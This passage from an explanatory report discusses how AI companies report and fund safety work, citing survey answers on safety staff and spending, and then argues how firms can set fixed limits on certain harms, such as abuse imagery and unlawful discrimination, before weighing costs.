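There is little data from more recent years. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers about their technical safety research teams, including roughly how many full-time staff they had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products.

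In its reply to the same survey, OpenAI pointed to money from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. OpenAI did not say in its reply how much will go to each area. The Foundation's grants also do not show what the company itself spends on making its products safe.

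After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used, so that percentage can't be compared with the 2023 pledge.

Even complete figures would need interpretation. A hundred researchers on biological weapons and five on bias might be a sensible division or a poor one, depending on how much one more researcher could achieve on each team. But if companies published yearly figures for the staff and computing power they devote to each type of risk, outsiders could at least see whether resources moved when a company changed its ranking.

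### Harms a company may not trade

So far, every harm has had a price. Many people object that some harms should not have one, usually citing child sexual abuse material and unlawful discrimination. An image generator's owner should not be able to argue that stopping it from producing abuse images would cost more per image than some other repair.

There are good reasons for this view. The people who save the money are not the ones who suffer the harm, and no later saving can compensate an abused child. The law also limits what a company may decide. And funding the cheapest reductions first can neglect the same people every year. If fixing the dialect gap always costs more per failure than fixing something else, the telephone company will never fix it, even though each quarter's decision will look reasonable by itself.

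But resources are limited even if a company refuses to set a price. No filter catches everything, and somebody has to choose how sensitive it should be. In the formula for deleting posts, treating a missed violation as infinitely bad lowers the threshold to zero, so the software would delete everything, including harmless posts such as holiday photographs. So any company that runs a filter has accepted some trade-off, even if it hasn't written it down.

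The more workable approach is to set a limit first and compare costs afterwards. Suppose that A, in the example of the three risks, is unlawful discrimination, and the company decides that it must remove at least $10,000 of A's harm whatever the alternatives. It spends $10,000 on A and the remaining $10,000 on B, which removes $30,000 of harm in total. This is $5,000 less than it would have removed by funding B and C, a difference the company can state openly and defend. It should still look for the cheapest way to meet the limit, since any money saved can go to C.

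This approach suits discrimination less well than it suits child abuse images. An employer in the United States or Britain can sometimes justify a practice that has unequal results, for instance by showing that the job requires it, but no such defence exists for selling a tool that makes child abuse images. Deciding whether unequal results are unlawful can therefore involve weighing the reasons for the practice before any limit applies.

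Limits also lose their meaning if there are too many. A company that sets firm limits on 15 harms but can afford to address only six will have to rank the harms after all, probably in private. If it cannot afford to meet a limit, it can withdraw the feature that causes the harm.
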